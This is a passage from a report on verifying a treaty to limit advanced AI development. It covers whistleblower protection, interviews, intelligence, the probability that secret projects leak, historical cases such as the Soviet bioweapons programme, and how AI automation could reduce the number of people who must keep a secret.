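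### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

Baker and colleagues' three personnel layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) all rely on how hard it is to keep a large group silent. They could also expose attacks on the technical safeguards. Breaking a chip's security takes rare skills, and one academic estimated that the United States has only 100–200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to offer most of the leading researchers a chance to report a violation, although a state could train others in secret.

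Under a treaty, a whistleblower has to fear a government as well as an employer. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the state has compromised the whistleblower's computer or is filming the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier secure a building near the prover's offices, and that the prover regularly send its relevant employees there. If they all go and every visit lasts the same amount of time, the visits do not reveal who talked.

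An employee who doesn't know about a violation may still know something that contradicts the state's declaration. Employees could use a supervised computer in the verifier's building to read the declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would watch the room without seeing the screen. An engineer who had worked with 5,000 chips would notice if the declaration mentioned only 2,000.

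The prover might leave well-informed employees off the list or send impostors. To detect this, the verifier could search publications and social media for missing names, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and compare the number of staff with the usual number for such work. The verifier could not invite everybody, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

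The draft superintelligence agreement would oblige states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Financial rewards are harder to arrange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty might have no such penalties to share, so the parties would need another source of money. Governments may also object to paying citizens to inform on their own country.

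*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had partly moral motives, so concern about the dangers of AI might prompt some people to speak out without a reward. But 57–67% suffered retaliation, and half had first reported the problem inside their own organisation. In a secret state project, reporting to a superior would alert the cheater and might expose the employee to arrest.

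Whistleblowers may also be too slow for a treaty. In the cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, it had lasted a median of three years, and in two cases 26 and 38 years, whereas the example training run on 100,000 chips takes 145 days. The sample contains only successful whistleblowers, mostly in the United States, so it probably overstates how well whistleblowing would work under a repressive government.

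The verifier would also have to work out which tips are true. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. A cheating state could make true tips harder to identify by submitting false ones.

### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews may expose violations that employees do not intend to reveal, for example if their accounts of a project's staff or chips contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The draft superintelligence agreement would let a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could intimidate the researcher.

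Lie detectors would not solve this problem, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could justify further investigation and suggests sponsoring research into better methods. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology.

Besides recruiting informants and intercepting messages, intelligence agencies can follow payments for chips or staff. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepts. Such operations could make real recruitment harder, because researchers would have to wonder whether a secret offer was a trap.

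Evidence of cheating can be harder to use than to find. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may keep a discovery to itself because publishing it could expose the informant or the method. If the state accused the cheater without publishing the evidence, other governments would have to trust an accusation they could not check.

An inspection could provide evidence that everyone can see. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a host would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse, although no state has yet requested such an inspection under it.

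### The arithmetic of a secret

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to come out. If each of *n* people has an independent yearly probability *q* of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ.

The table assumes *q* is 2%, which is only an illustration. Its first time limit is 115 days, because other states need 30 days to stop the 145-day example run. The 287 people in the last row are the contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4.

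| People who know | Revealed within 115 days | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| 100 | 47% | 87% | 98% |
| 287 | 84% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

A secret project is therefore much more exposed if the state must first spend two years building a data centre. Insiders in open societies do talk about AI projects. According to AIWI, which tracks such disclosures, three people directly involved in Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, helped reveal that it had stalled. But they did not have to fear a state security service.

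A state can lower the risk of exposure by choosing who learns the secret. If it selects people so loyal that each has only a 0.1% yearly chance of revealing it, the chance that 100 people will expose the project within a year falls from 87% to under 10%. That is too low to deter a state that stands to lose four times what it could gain, for which the threshold is 20%.

The formula also fails if the same pressure silences everyone. Suppose the state's threats have a 50% chance of silencing the whole workforce. If they fail, each person has a 4% chance of talking within a year. Each person's overall chance of talking is still 2%, but the chance of exposure with 100 people is only 49%. Adding another 900 people would raise it to just 50%, because nobody talks if the threats work.

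Harack and colleagues expect a determined state to use methods such as hiding the violation from everyone who visits the verifier, employing only loyal staff, or threatening employees' families. The verifier could hardly prove that none of this had happened. They therefore expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in settings such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and consider both whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective.

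The sceptical view seems right for a small military team, because the state can vet each member. It is less convincing for a large hidden data centre, which also needs builders, suppliers, technicians and accountants. Evading one kind of detection can require involving even more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre underwater to avoid satellites and has to hire one of the few companies that know how to build underwater data centres.

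### What happened to earlier secret programmes

Intelligence agencies have exposed nuclear work that inspectors had not found. Other states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Intelligence also led the IAEA to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so detection did not end its programme.

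The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in 1975 but secretly continued to develop them, with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

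If 10,000 of those employees knew the secret, each person's yearly chance of revealing it would have had to be only about one in 200,000 for the group to have even odds of staying silent for 14 years. That is 4,000 times lower than the 2% in the table. Many employees probably did not know the real purpose of their work, and those who did had good reason to fear the security services. The biological weapons treaty also had no inspectors for them to talk to.

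Isolating a workforce does not guarantee secrecy either. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the United States built the town of Los Alamos for its atomic bomb project in 1943, left it off maps and brought in families under code names. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

AI could make secrets easier to keep by replacing the people who might reveal them. In June 2026 Scher reported that leading AI companies were trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work. Humans were still important, but Scher expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. Most AI research now needs both experts and computing power. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the experts' work, "only compute is needed".

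Suppose 100 people know about a hidden project: 60 researchers and engineers, 25 builders and technicians, and 15 managers and officials. If each has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI replaces all but five of the researchers and engineers, 45 people remain and the chance falls to 60%. If a cover story also deceives the builders and technicians, only 20 people know, and the chance is 33%. AI that speeds up the project would reduce the risk of exposure further by leaving less time for anyone to talk.

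Some people would still have to know about the cheating. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, as data-centre staff and perhaps as supervisors of the AI systems. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether AI companies could automate their research in secret, considers the objection that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. Even with fewer people to recruit, these agencies could still intercept messages or break into computers.

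Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or never train it, but the people who made that choice would then know about the violation, though there might be very few of them.

With fewer possible informants, verification would depend more on finding the chips. That may not be enough to stop secret research. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes many more chips, which gives the verifier a better chance of finding the project.
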